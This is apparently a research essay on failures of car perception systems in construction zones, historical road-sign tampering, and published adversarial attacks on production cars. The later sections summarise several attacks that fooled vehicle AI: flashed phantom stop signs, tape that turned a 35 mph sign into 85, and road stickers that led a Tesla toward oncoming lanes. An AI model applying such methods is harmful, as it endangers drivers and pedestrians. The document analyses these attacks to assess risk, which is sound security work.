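The Minnesota Department of Transportation commissioned a study that comes closer to the problem of conflicting lines. Its tender, reproduced by BidNet Direct, required tests of temporary markers and drums with the old line still in place, and of removed and masked lines. SRF Consulting, the engineering firm that ran the study, says in *Steering the Future* that the vehicles were a Tesla Model Y, a Toyota Corolla, a Hyundai Elantra and a Volvo semi-tractor, whose camera is much higher.

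SRF Consulting's *New Podcast Episode* describes a team that tested four systems in 15 scenarios on a closed track and then in live construction zones. On the track, all four did well in a variety of layouts and disengaged only momentarily. Some intermittently lost the markings where the team had removed or masked them. Many did not treat a line of drums or cones as the edge of a lane, and the driver sometimes had to intervene immediately to avoid a collision.

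Water blasting was the best way to remove the old lines, while grinding them off or covering them with black tape could sometimes confuse the systems. The tape has straight edges of its own and may shine in low sun.

These accounts come from the contractor and contain no error rates. The researchers also had no access to the manufacturers' software, so they used a separate camera system as a proxy to interpret how the vehicles responded. The study therefore shows that removed lines and cones can cause trouble, but not how often.

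### Two lanes 1.5 metres apart

Parallel ghost markings are difficult. For example, if crews move a 3.5-metre lane 1.5 metres to the right and remove the old lines badly, the camera can detect four lines instead of two.

| Line | Position relative to the centre of the old lane |
|---|---|
| Old left line | 1.75 m to the left |
| New left line | 0.25 m to the left |
| Old right line | 1.75 m to the right |
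| New right line | 3.25 m to the right |

Software that expects a lane between 2.5 and 4.5 metres wide can rule out pairs that mix an old line with a new one. The new left line and the old right line are 2 metres apart, and the old left line and the new right line are 5 metres apart. But the old pair and the new pair both form a lane 3.5 metres wide, so the software cannot tell them apart by width.

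If a car 1.9 metres wide stays in the old lane, its left side is 70 centimetres over the new left line. A car of the same width in the middle of the next lane would be 10 centimetres from it. A truck 2.55 metres wide in the same position would overlap the first car's path by more than 20 centimetres.

The driver has little time to correct this. If the new lane shifts sideways over 50 metres and the car is travelling at 90 km/h, the shift takes two seconds. The gap between the car and the new line on its left starts at 80 centimetres and shrinks by 75 centimetres per second, so the car crosses the line about 1.1 seconds after the shift begins.

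A simple system might choose the *stronger line*. Suppose the new lines use the same orange paint as in Lebanon and the badly removed white lines still have an R_L of 60 (an invented value). On the first night the new lines are about four times as bright as the old ones, and the car follows them. After about 14 weeks the orange paint has faded below 60, and the car starts to follow the old lane, even though its software hasn't changed. Rain or low sun could also change the strengths of the lines within minutes. When the strengths are nearly equal, the system might alternate between the two lanes and make the car weave.

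German law requires drivers to follow the *newer line*, which is identified by its yellow paint. Where temporary lines are white, the software can judge their age only by how bright they look, so in effect it chooses the stronger line. A rule that gives yellow lines priority can also fail. If crews restore the white lines after the work but leave traces of yellow, the car may give priority to the traces. White paint may also look yellow at sunset.

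Following the *car ahead* relies on another driver's understanding of the signs and cones. That usually works, but there is no car to follow on an empty road at night. When there is one, it may be about to take an exit, or its own software may be following the ghost markings. It is also an imprecise guide to the centre of a lane. On a section of Indiana road with ordinary markings, Williamson and Lin found that 74% of drivers in the left lane kept to the left side of it. An offset of half a metre is already a third of the distance between the two candidate lanes.

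A system can combine all this evidence and return control to the driver when the clues conflict. But in this example, if it detects the conflict only when the shift begins, the driver would have about a second to respond. It needs to recognise the construction zone earlier, from warning signs or up-to-date map data.

### Driver assistance in a construction zone

The most serious recent case with published vehicle data happened in Anhui, China, on 29 March 2025. A Xiaomi SU7 approached a construction zone at 116 km/h while using Navigation on Autopilot, which steers and controls speed on highways. Barriers closed its lane and diverted traffic to the opposite carriageway. CarNewsChina's *First fatal accident involving Xiaomi SU7 claims three lives on Chinese highway* (2025) reports Xiaomi's account that the system detected an obstacle, issued an alert and began to slow the car. The driver then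 took over, but the car hit a concrete barrier at about 97 km/h, and all three people in it died.

The driver took over within a second of the warning, and the car crashed three seconds later, according to KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash*. A car slowing from 116 to 97 km/h covers about 120 metres in four seconds. Stopping from 116 km/h would take about 97 metres, with 32 covered during a one-second reaction and 65 under emergency braking at 8 metres per second squared. This leaves just over 20 metres, less than the car covered in a second. The published times may be rounded to whole seconds, so even a driver who immediately braked as hard as possible might not have stopped in time.

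Fortune (2025) reports that the system had earlier issued alerts because the driver apparently was not holding the steering wheel. By July 2025, Chinese regulators were finalising stricter driver-assistance rules in response to the crash, according to the OECD's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 Crash Prompts China to Tighten Assisted-Driving AI Regulations* (2025), an AI-generated summary.

According to Xiaomi, the system detected the blocked lane too late. The old lane lines may have contributed by leading towards the barrier, but the published timeline does not establish that. The 2018 Mountain View crash is better evidence that a misleading line can lead a car into a barrier, though it did not happen in a construction zone.

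### Robotaxis in construction zones

Robotaxis have more sensors than most cars with driver assistance, but they make errors in construction zones too. In August 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, entered a San Francisco street under repair and got stuck in wet concrete.

The most detailed record comes from Waymo's 2026 recall of 3,871 robotaxis. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events that occurred on three days.

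| Date in 2026 | Place | Events | What the cars did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April | Phoenix | 1 | Drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned freeway construction zone |
| 19 April | Phoenix | 5 | The same |
| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | Drove between the cones of a lane closure into lanes with active construction |

The Phoenix events were false negatives, because the cars did not recognise the signs. The Bay Area events are harder to classify, because Waymo attributed them to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first would be a planning error and the second a perception error. Lidar can measure the positions of cones accurately, but the software still has to work out that they close the lane.

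As at the intersection in Joppa, the failures came in clusters. Five cars failed on one day and seven on another, presumably because many cars with the same software encountered the same closures. The recall report omits the number of successful encounters and mentions "other events" without giving their number, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

Waymo restricted freeway driving after the Phoenix events, and again on 19 May. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) described highway service as paused later that month. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* includes a video in which a Bay Area couple say their Waymo sped through a construction zone with police following.

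Waymo then updated the software to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow down when the car may be in one. It also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance, which addresses the problem of outdated maps. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June, and all the driverless cars had the new software by 29 June.

There appears to be no comparable recall of a driver-assistance system over construction zones, but this is only weak evidence that such systems handle them better. Waymo owns its cars and can review what they did, while a driver who takes over from the system at a row of cones may never report it.

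### Misleading lines and missing lines

Some failures in construction zones resemble the effect of a deliberate attack because the camera detects a plausible line that leads the wrong way, while in others the camera only loses the lane markings.

| Situation | What the software has to work with | Resembles an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ghost marking parallel to the new lane | A second plausible lane | Yes |
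| Old line left in place behind new cones | A clear line into a closed area | Yes |
| Traces of yellow after the white lines return | A false line that seems to have priority | Yes |
| Lines hidden by snow or salt | Few or no lines | No |
| Unrecognised cones with no old line beside them | No detected edge | No |
| Missed ramp-closure sign | No detected closure | No |

When a system loses a lane line, it can disengage and hand back control, as the vehicles in Minnesota did, but mistaking a ghost marking for a valid line does not trigger that response.

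Researchers have documented the second group, which includes the Phoenix events and the lost markings in Minnesota, better than the first. For the first group, the evidence is mainly the Minnesota team's remark that grinding and black tape can confuse the systems, and geometry like that in the worked example. A parallel ghost marking is the closest natural counterpart to a false line added by an attacker, but nobody seems to have published how often production cars follow one.

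## Records of tampering with signs and signals: how often people attack the road

People stole, shot and painted road signs long before cars could read them, mostly without wanting to mislead anyone. A teenager who steals a stop sign to hang on a bedroom wall endangers other people but doesn't mean to cause an error, so the theft is not a deliberate attack. Even so, records of tampering are the best guide to how often people interfere with the road and why.

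### The Florida stop sign

Shortly before midnight on 7 February 1996, Kevin Farr drove into a rural junction in Hillsborough County, Florida, and a truck hit his car from the side. Farr and his two passengers, all aged 18, died. Investigators found the junction's stop sign on the ground nearby.

Suspicion fell on Thomas Miller, Christopher Cole and Nissa Baillie, who shared a mobile home less than three miles away. They admitted stealing about 20 road signs in the area, "for a rush" in Cole's words, but always denied touching this one. A jury convicted all three of manslaughter in May 1997. The Los Angeles Times' *For Fallen Stop Sign, Vandals Face Life* (1997) describes the case as probably the first in America in which vandalizing a traffic sign led to a multiple manslaughter conviction. The judge sentenced them to 30 years in prison, suspended after 15, although he told Cole he did not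 believe any of them had meant to cause a death, according to The Spokesman-Review.

The Florida District Court of Appeal reversed Miller's manslaughter convictions in *Miller v. State* (2001) and Baillie's on the same day in *Baillie v. State* (2001). *Miller v. State* calls the evidence purely circumstantial. Only one of the 21 stolen signs that the state produced at the trial was a stop sign. Witnesses said the sign at the junction was still standing the day before the crash, while the defendants said they had taken the other signs on a Friday several days earlier. One friend put the thefts later, testifying "I believe they said the day before", but the prosecutor twice told the jury that the friend was "relatively certain". The court reversed Miller's convictions largely because of that misquotation and an improper appeal to a deputy's views on body language. One of the three judges thought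 the evidence should never have reached a jury.

Prosecutors dropped the manslaughter charges in May 2001. According to the National Registry of Exonerations, a driver saw a large truck reversing towards the sign the day before the crash, and found the sign on the ground when he came back from lunch. The friend also said after the trial that he had lied about the date. It is therefore possible that nobody tampered with the sign, but a road-safety article from Iowa State University presents the case as fatal vandalism.

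The sign's absence was dangerous whatever brought it down, though most drivers got through the junction safely. At least 11 witnesses at the trial had noticed the fallen sign in the 24 hours before the crash, and none had reported it. A camera would have been no better than Farr at seeing a sign that lay face down in the grass, but a car with the stop sign in its map might have stopped.

Deaths of this kind appear to be rare. The Iowa State article cites an average of two deaths a year attributed to vandalised or stolen signs in seven states that keep records, which could mean two in each state or two across all seven. If investigators elsewhere were as quick to assume vandalism as they were in Florida, some of those deaths may have had other causes.

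### How many signs people damage

In 2012 a vehicle with cameras and lidar recorded 97,314 signs along more than 6,000 miles of Utah's state highways, and an operator searched the daytime images for damage. *Prediction of Traffic Sign Vandalism That Obstructs Critical Messages to Drivers* (Khalilikhah and Heaslip, 2017) reports that vandals had damaged about 1,500 of the signs, or 1.5%. The vandalism consisted of stickers, paint, graffiti, dents and gunshots. Almost 7% of the signs had damage of some kind, most of it from weather, age or accidents.

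The 1.5% is a snapshot, not a yearly rate. If vandals damage a share r of the signs each year and each damaged sign stays up for an average of D years, the share damaged at any one time is roughly

P = r · D.

With P at 1.5%, the rate of tampering would be 3% a year if tampered-with signs stay up for six months, and 0.3% a year if they stay up for five years. The survey also left out signs on local streets and stolen signs, which leave nothing to photograph. An operator looking at pictures taken at highway speed may have missed small stickers.

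In early 2005, researchers rode with sign crews on night inspections in North Carolina. *Field Investigation of Highway Sign Damage Rates and Inspector Accuracy*, by Immaneni, Rasdorf and colleagues, reports that about 2.3% of the inspected signs were damaged badly enough each year to need replacing. Their earlier work had assumed 5%, based on the state's accounts. The final report to the state's transport department attributes 1.3% a year to people and 0.9% to natural causes. The state had about 970,000 signs, so people would have ruined roughly 12,600 a year.

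Several other figures in circulation are much higher, or measure something else.

| Place | Measure | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Utah, 2012 | Signs with vandalised faces at one time | 1.5% |
| North Carolina, 2005 | Signs ruined by people | 1.3% a year |
| Tampa area, 1997 | Signs vandalised, knocked down or stolen | 25% of all signs ever put up |
| Iowa | Signs vandalised | 10% a year |
| Part of Wyoming, 2024–25 | Vandalised or destroyed signs among those due for replacement | 11% |

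The Tampa figure is a county engineer's estimate from the time of the stop-sign trial, and it covers a sign's whole life. Assuming a sign lasts 15 years, a 25% chance of loss or damage over that time works out to about 1.9% a year, close to the North Carolina rate for all damage. The Iowa figure comes from Iowa State University's *How Many Bullet Holes Does It Take to Kill a Sign?* (2019), which introduces the estimate with "it is believed" and does not explain it.

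*Sign vandalism costs Wyoming taxpayers, compromises highway safety* (2024), from the state's transport department, lists 476 signs due for replacement in one district. Vandals had damaged or destroyed 53, and another 55 were missing. These counts give a share of replacements and can't be turned into a rate of tampering without the number of signs inspected. They show that theft can be about as common as visible damage, so a survey of signs still standing may miss half the tampering.

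### Which signs, and by what means

Vandals in Utah seem to have chosen signs that were easy to reach in places where nobody was watching. They had damaged 2.46% of signs mounted 5 to 7 feet above the road but only 0.12% of those above 10 feet. The rate was 2.15% in rural areas and 0.88% in urban ones. Someone trying to affect as many cars as possible would choose busy roads instead. Because fewer drivers pass rural signs, a driver is less likely to meet a vandalised sign than the average per sign suggests.

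The types of sign people vandalise do not suggest an intention to cause crashes either. Red signs, which include stop signs, had a vandalism rate of 1.70%, close to the average. Yellow warning signs had the highest rate, at 3.69%, and turn and curve signs alone made up 30% of all vandalised signs. Defacing a curve warning can be dangerous, but these signs are also low, rural and numerous, which may be why so many are vandalised.

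Stop signs made up a much larger share of the records in Iowa than in Utah. Harris (1992), in *Engineering Study for Reducing Sign Vandalism*, collected 3,653 incidents from five Iowa counties between autumn 1983 and 1987, of which 710 (19%) involved stop signs. In Utah, stop and yield signs together made up only 2% of vandalised signs. The difference probably has more to do with how and where signs were counted than with vandals' preferences. The Iowa records include stolen signs and come from county roads, where stop signs are more common than on state highways. Crews also tend to replace damaged stop signs first, so a one-time survey finds fewer of them.

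Harris also recorded the means.

| What happened to the sign | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Broken | 38% |
| Stolen | 34% |
| Shot | 11% |
| Pulled out | 6% |
| Painted | 2% |
| Bent | 1% |
| Other | 8% |

Some of the signs may have been broken by accident. In a 1990 survey, most of the county engineers who responded said the worst damage came from vehicles running over posts or pulling them out, and a few mentioned farm machinery. About half of the sign shootings took place between October and January, the main hunting season.

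Only the painted signs resemble a researcher's test of an attack on a camera, which changes the face of a sign and leaves it standing. Applying the 2% share for painted signs to the North Carolina rate gives about one sign in 3,800 a year. That is probably too low, since the North Carolina crews were looking at signs still in place. Counting only signs that vandals painted, shot or bent raises the painted share to 14%, or about one sign in 540 a year. This estimate is very rough because it combines data from two states and two decades, and it includes painted signs that a camera could still read.

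### Signals and electronic signs

Fewer people can tamper with traffic signals, because this usually requires access to a locked cabinet or a computer. The best-documented American case involved Gabriel Murillo and Kartik Patel, traffic engineers for the city of Los Angeles. On 21 August 2006, the eve of a two-day strike by their union, they hacked into the city's signal control system and disconnected the control boxes at four junctions. Prosecutors said they also changed computer codes to prevent managers from reactivating the lights (Los Angeles Times, 2007). The signals took four days to restore, and there were no reported accidents. Both men pleaded guilty to a felony (Los Angeles Times, *Traffic engineers admit hacking*, 2008).

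Accounts differ about what drivers saw. Automotive Fleet's *Engineers hacked L.A. traffic system as part of labor protest* describes extremely long red lights on the most congested approaches, and reports a sentence of two years' probation. If its description of the lights is right, a camera and a human driver would both have read them correctly. An attacker who changes the signal itself doesn't need to exploit a weakness in a car's perception, and the change affects every road user at once.

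Researchers at the University of Michigan showed in 2014 that an outsider could also take control of signals. They examined a network of wirelessly connected junctions and found unencrypted radio links and factory-default passwords. They could change the lights, but not give a green light to conflicting directions, because a separate hardware unit detects such conflicts and switches the junction to flashing red. A road agency had authorised the research, so it does not belong in a count of crimes, but it shows that good security alone does not explain the small number of known signal attacks.

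Portable message boards are easier targets. In January 2009 somebody changed roadwork signs in Austin, Texas, to warn of zombies, and pranksters elsewhere copied the idea. KSL's *West Jordan police investigate hacked sign that displayed racist slur* describes a case in Utah in which the culprit could face charges of vandalism and interfering with a traffic control device. Neither message was about how to drive, but a car's camera might accept a false speed limit on the same board.

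In April 2025 somebody altered the audio of crosswalk buttons in several Silicon Valley cities, so that pedestrians heard imitations of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. The usual recordings help blind people cross, so the prank could have harmed them, but it did not change the lights that drivers see.

### What the people responsible wanted

In a 1985 survey of 506 Iowa teenagers, 20% had been part of a group that took a sign, 14% of one that shot at a sign, and 5% of one that painted a sign. In a 1992 telephone survey of 194 Iowa college students, 22% of the men and 5% of the women said they had been involved in a theft. The most common reason was that they liked the sign's message and wanted the sign in their rooms. About a quarter mentioned peer pressure. Cowboy State Daily's *People Steal Wyoming’s Road Signs Because They Think They’re “Cool”* (2024) gives much the same reason in its headline.

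Moab Sun News' *Commissioners ask that graffiti stop* (2022) reports that people in a Utah county put stickers on traffic signs to protest noise. The stickers were meant for people to read, so any camera error they caused would be a natural misreading.

| Apparent motive | Example | Means |
|---|---|---|
| Theft for decoration or excitement | Iowa students, the three Florida defendants | Unbolting signs or pulling up posts |
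| Prank or abuse | Zombie warnings, the slur in West Jordan, crosswalk voices | Altering electronic messages |
| Protest | Stickers about noise in Utah | Stickers |
| Labour dispute | Los Angeles signals | Illegal computer access and changed codes |
| Intent to injure | None of these cases | |

Someone may have sabotaged a sign to hurt people even though the last row is empty, because the table lists examples rather than a sample, and people who intend to injure have good reason to hide it. But the surveys also suggest that this intent is uncommon, since students could explain sign theft without mentioning any wish to harm drivers.

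People who tamper with signs and signals generally use whatever they already have, such as a spanner, a rifle or inside knowledge. Most of the sign tampering in the Iowa figures was cheap and crude, with breaking, stealing, shooting, pulling out and bending accounting for 90% of incidents. The Los Angeles engineers used a more technical method, but it was probably easy for them because changing signal settings was close to their ordinary work.

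We cannot tell from the records whether someone trying to fool a camera would also tamper crudely. When only people read signs and signals, a change they barely noticed had no effect, so there was no reason to make it. Crews are also more likely to notice crude damage and record it.

### Cones on robotaxis

Driverless cars gave some people a new reason to interfere with vehicles. In July 2023 Safe Street Rebel, a San Francisco group protesting against the planned expansion of robotaxi services in the city, published videos of people placing traffic cones on the bonnets of robotaxis. The cars stopped and did not move until somebody removed the cone. Crowds set fire to Waymo cars in San Francisco in February 2024 and in Los Angeles in June 2025.

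These incidents are evidence that some people are hostile enough towards automated cars to interfere with them. They also show that disabling one takes little skill. A cone costs a few dollars, requires no knowledge of the software and makes a good video. The protesters wanted the public to see what they were doing, so a sticker that quietly changes how a car reads a speed limit would have been useless to them. The man in the stop-sign T-shirt described earlier also wanted an audience.

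Hostility toward robotaxis may not extend to cars with driver assistance. Stopping an empty robotaxi inconveniences the large company that owns it and the drivers behind it. A car with lane keeping looks like any other car and has a person at the wheel, so someone who altered a sign to affect such cars could not choose which driver to endanger.

### What an empty record can show

Suppose that somebody reviews n cases of tampering and finds none in which a person used a sticker or marking designed to fool a car's camera. If such attacks make up a share p of all cases, and the cases are independent, the probability of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

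p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 1,500 cases, the number of vandalised signs in Utah, the upper bound would be 0.2%.

But the Utah survey does not supply this zero. The operator recorded damage that a person could see, and had no reason in 2012 to ask whether a sticker would deceive a camera. Any designed sticker would have gone into the same category as a band's logo. The Iowa records are older still. A zero counts as evidence only if the reviewer would have recognised an attack, so the formula needs another term. If d is the probability of recognising one, the bound becomes

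p ≈ 3 / (n · d).

| Chance of recognising an attack | Upper bound with 1,500 cases |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 2% |
| 1% | 20% |
| 0% | None |

For most existing records, d is probably close to zero. A road worker who finds a small sticker on a speed sign will peel it off or ignore it. A driver whose car displays the wrong limit is likely to blame the car, since cars also misread signs that nobody has tampered with. Even after a crash, the police would need the camera images, the software's classification of the sign, and evidence that somebody designed the sticker to cause the misreading. NHTSA's request to Tesla for the classification of every relevant sign and light is the kind of inquiry that could uncover an attack, but it covers few incidents. It is therefore hard to establish whether anybody has committed this crime yet.

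Tampering also comes in sprees, which weakens the bound further. The three Florida defendants took about 20 signs over a couple of hours. If vandals damaged the 1,500 signs in Utah 20 at a time, there would be only 75 independent cases, and the upper bound would be 4% even with perfect recognition.

A small share can still be a meaningful number. If 0.2% of the signs that people ruined in North Carolina had carried a designed sticker, the state would have had about 25 such signs a year.

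### Whether the past rate will last

A low rate of malicious tampering in the past is a reason to expect a low rate in future. Anyone with a spanner has always been able to remove a stop sign, and removing one can kill. Courts have done little to deter it. Harris describes an Iowa organisation that had about 40 stolen signs and devices and agreed to a $2,000 fine and community service, but the judge suspended the fine. If few people sabotage signs to injure others, even though it is easy and often lightly punished, the most likely explanation is that few people want to. Software that reads signs does not make more people want to. Someone who does want to injure strangers on the road can also throw a rock from a bridge, which endangers any car, whether or not it uses such software.

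The opposing argument is that automation changes what tampering can achieve. Before cars could read signs, an attacker gained nothing from a change that human drivers would overlook. Now such a change might affect some cars without leaving an obvious trace, and the same design might work on every car with the same software. Such tampering could appeal to people who would never have pulled up a stop sign, such as extortionists, competitors, or people who want to discredit automated driving. The cones support part of this argument, because they show that a new technology can create a motive absent from decades of vandalism records.

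Past records are better evidence of people's intentions than of the methods they will use. Few people seem to want to cause crashes, given how easy it has been for decades, and automation adds little to what they could already do. The records are almost no help in estimating how many people would tamper with signs to embarrass a manufacturer or make money, because tampering used to gain them nothing. Their number could grow without showing up in any current count. So far, people who have publicly acted against automated cars have preferred traffic cones and fire to tampering with signs.

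Road agencies could improve the evidence on attacks at modest cost by running a camera system during their regular inspections. Signs that the inspector reads easily but the camera misreads would be worth checking more closely. Most of these misreadings would probably come from glare, dirt or an ordinary sticker, but the agency would have a chance of recognising a deliberate attack.

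## Trials of deliberate attacks on production cars, set beside the natural failures

Researchers have published many attacks on sign recognition, but few were tested on production cars. *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner, 2023) lists 19 studies, most of which attacked research models trained on public collections of sign images. These studies can show that a neural network makes an error, but a car may discard that error before it affects the display or the brakes.

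The trials on production cars are easier to interpret when compared with the errors that similar systems make without an attack. If an attack exploits a weakness that ordinary scenes already expose, the manufacturer has a reason to fix it anyway. The risk depends on whether the attack makes errors more frequent or only causes one at a place the attacker chooses, and on whether an attentive driver would notice.

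### A stop sign flashed on a screen

Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues tested a deliberate counterpart to the printed school-bus billboard. In *Demo*, a short paper for a 2021 workshop, they report inserting a stop sign into half a second of a McDonald's advertisement and playing it on a 42-inch television in the middle of a campus road. A Tesla Model X using Autopilot stopped. Ben-Gurion University's *Split-Second 'Phantom' Images Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot*, a reprint of a WIRED article, reports that an image shown for 0.42 seconds reliably fooled the Tesla, running the newest Autopilot version at the time, and that an eighth of a second was enough to fool an aftermarket Mobileye device.

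The software makes the same mistake with both billboards, taking a picture of a stop sign for a real one. The flash also depends on the software accepting a sign quickly. At 35 mph a car travels about 8 metres in half a second. Over that distance, a real sign 50 metres away grows by 19% in the image and a picture on a billboard 200 metres away grows by 4%, so the software has few frames to detect the difference. Making the car wait longer before accepting a sign would defeat the flash but not the poster, which stays up for weeks.

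The poster would probably fool more cars, because every passing car can see it, while a flash reaches only the cars that have the screen in view at that moment. If the stop sign flashed once a minute and each car had the screen in view for six seconds (both figures are invented), about one car in ten would see the sign. Flashing the sign gives the attacker control over the timing and leaves less evidence.

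Mirsky told WIRED that "the driver won't even notice at all", and the team wrote an algorithm to find parts of the picture that attract little attention. A driver who happened to look at the screen could still see an image shown for half a second. But drivers should be watching the road, and one who missed the image wouldn't know why the car had stopped.

The Model X's radar did not prevent the error. Charlie Miller, then a security engineer at Cruise, told WIRED that lidar would have. That is plausible for a distant billboard but less certain for a small screen at close range. Nassi warned that a car will probably have some accidents if it ignores every sign its other sensors cannot confirm.

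### Altered speed-limit signs

McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes a trial on a 2016 Model S and a 2016 Model X, both with a Mobileye camera system. The security company's researchers first put several specially designed stickers on a 35 mph sign, and the camera read it as 85. They then removed stickers until only a small piece of ordinary tape was left, and the camera still read 85.

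In a driving test, the cruise control adopted the false limit and the car began to speed up. This seemed to work only with the first version of the cruise control, and only when the driver tapped its lever twice. The driver braked well before the car reached 85 mph, so the 50 mph in MIT Technology Review's headline, *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour*, is the difference between the two limits, not the speed the car gained.

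This attack closely resembles a natural misreading because the tape was so simple. Mud or a band's sticker in the same place might have had the same effect, though it is unclear how often that would happen by chance. McAfee's own laboratory software could still read signs with stickers in random places, but the car's camera was evidently easier to fool.

The tape caused an error of 50 mph, much larger than the 10 mph by which the Tesla was usually wrong in Thatcham's road test. A filter for invalid limits would catch 85 on almost any American road, but not the 45 that the laboratory software read on another altered 35 sign.

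Many people who saw the taped sign did not realise that anyone had changed it. A driver would be more likely to notice the display showing 85 in a 35 zone, or the car accelerating.

McAfee also tested a 2020 vehicle with a newer Mobileye camera. The altered signs did not fool it, but the company called this testing "very limited". ITPro's *McAfee researchers trick Tesla autopilot with a strip of tape* also mentions failed attempts on newer Teslas. Those failures are weak evidence that sign reading had improved, because Tesla had stopped using Mobileye hardware and, according to McAfee, its newest cars at the time did not appear to read traffic signs.

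*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial system and reports consistent errors in real driving. Pavlitska and colleagues describe the alterations as grey shadows on speed-limit signs, which a driver could easily take for shade, dirt or ordinary weathering.

### Small marks on the road

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) reports two attacks on the lane detection of a Tesla Model S with 2018 software. The team could hide a real lane line only with patches so conspicuous that a driver would probably notice them. The team also put small stickers on the road at an intersection, and the car, with automatic steering on, treated them as a lane line and followed them towards the oncoming lane.

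The team suspected that Tesla had trained the software on many broken and partly hidden lines. Such training would help a car follow worn paint but also make it more likely to accept faint marks, which is the threshold tradeoff again. *Too Good to Be Safe*, a follow-up by Jing, Tang and colleagues on the same model and software, also attributes the error to over-sensitivity.

The natural counterparts of the sticker attack are ghost lines, and the pavement joints and kerbs that cars in Connecticut mistook for lane lines. The Drive's *You Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot by Placing Small Stickers on the Ground* similarly compared the attack to the strange markings in construction zones. The attack therefore used a familiar weakness, but an intersection was an unusually favourable place for it, because lane lines often stop there and the car had few other lines to follow. In Indiana, the systems ignored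 every ghost marking, but they usually had valid lines to follow as well.

Jing and colleagues acknowledge that a driver who knew about the attack and paid full attention to the road might notice the marks. They argue that it would be too late by then, because the car moved 5.1 metres off course in 0.918 seconds at about 40 km/h, and drivers need 1.20 to 1.35 seconds to react to something unexpected.

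That time cannot be right for a car that starts out driving straight. To move 5.1 metres sideways in 0.918 seconds, it would need a sideways acceleration of at least

a = 2 · 5.1 / 0.918² ≈ 12 metres per second squared,

which is more than ordinary tyres can provide. The figure matches a car that instantly turns 30 degrees and continues in a straight line. With a more realistic 3 metres per second squared, moving over and straightening up would take about 2.6 seconds. A driver who reacted after 1.2 seconds would already be about 2 metres off course, so the danger is real, but the driver would have some chance to limit it.

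Tesla confirmed to Jing and colleagues that the marks could change the car's behaviour, and stressed that drivers must pay full attention. A Tesla spokesperson had called the original attack unrealistic, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hackers trick Tesla's Autopilot into veering towards oncoming traffic*.

### Thirty combinations on four cars

Each of these demonstrations used only one or two car models. Wang and colleagues, who discovered that many cars remember signs, ran a broader test on four cars from model years 2023 and 2024. They used sticker attacks from earlier studies (Eykholt et al., 2018; Zhao et al., 2019; Jia et al., 2022) that were meant to stop a car from detecting a sign.

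The team had no access to the cars' software, so it designed the stickers against two publicly available types of recognition model and tested whether the effect carried over to the cars, which researchers call *transfer*. It also had to rebuild the earlier attacks, because none of the teams behind them had released their code. On research models, two of the rebuilt attacks worked about as well as the originals and the third worked better, so poor copies probably don't explain the results on the cars.

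Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limits, with one able to read both, which gave five pairs of car and sign. Three attacks and two recognition models brought the total to 30 combinations, and the team tested each one three times. An attack counted as successful only if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. The cars displayed the unaltered signs in all 15 comparison runs.

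| Attack | Published success in transferring to other research models | Successful combinations on cars |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| Jia and colleagues | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

The attack with the best published results failed on every car. Two other attacks hid stop signs from the same car, the only one that could read both stop signs and speed-limit signs. They worked in all three runs, but neither could hide a speed-limit sign from that car. The researchers reported the weakness to the manufacturer.

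With only three runs for each combination of car and sticker design, a combination that never succeeded could still have a true success rate of up to 63% (a one-sided 95% limit, assuming independent runs). But every combination either failed all three times or succeeded all three times. Mixed results would be likely if each outcome were mainly due to chance, so the outcome probably depends mainly on the car and the sticker design.

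Stop signs with ordinary graffiti or stickers are the natural counterpart to signs altered by attackers. The cars read the deliberately altered signs in 84 of 90 runs, although experts had designed the alterations to hide the signs. Ordinary stickers of similar size therefore probably hide few signs from these cars in good light. The team tested only on sunny afternoons, so the result may not hold at dusk or in rain.

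The two successful designs raised the one vulnerable car's error rate from none in three runs to three in three. Wang and colleagues could not explain why this car was easier to fool than the research models. A test with ordinary stickers of the same size in the same places would have shown whether the designs mattered or the car was just poor at reading partly covered stop signs. A human driver watching the road would still recognise the sign.

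The team estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That is too generous, because it includes the sales of five brands although the team tested only four. The team named five models to conceal which four it had used. If the untested one was the Toyota, the other four brands would account for only about 19%. The estimate also assumes that every model of a brand behaves like the one tested.

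### How memory affects an attack

A car that remembers signs needs to detect a sign only once, so memory hinders attacks that hide signs and helps those that fake them. If each kind of attack has a 50% chance of working at each of five independent attempts at detection, the hiding attack succeeds overall 3% of the time and the fake sign 97%. A hiding attack's overall success is therefore limited by the distance at which it works worst. Wang and colleagues tested Eykholt's stickers against a research model that the attacker knew completely. The stickers worked in 56.8% of frames on average, but in only 10% of those taken 5 to 10 metres from the sign. After accounting for memory, the team estimated an overall success rate of 6.6%.

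Memory could explain much of the difference between research models and cars. Against unfamiliar research models, the three attacks hid a stop sign in 39.1% of frames on average. Allowing for memory reduced the estimated success rate to 12.6%. On the real cars, the attacks succeeded in 2 of the 12 stop-sign combinations, or 17%. That sample is tiny, but it doesn't suggest that the cars' cameras resisted these attacks much better than the research models did.

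This explanation fits the results for individual cars less well. The vulnerable car was one of the three that remembered signs, while the car without that memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition. Memory may protect cars in general, but differences in their recognition software must also matter.

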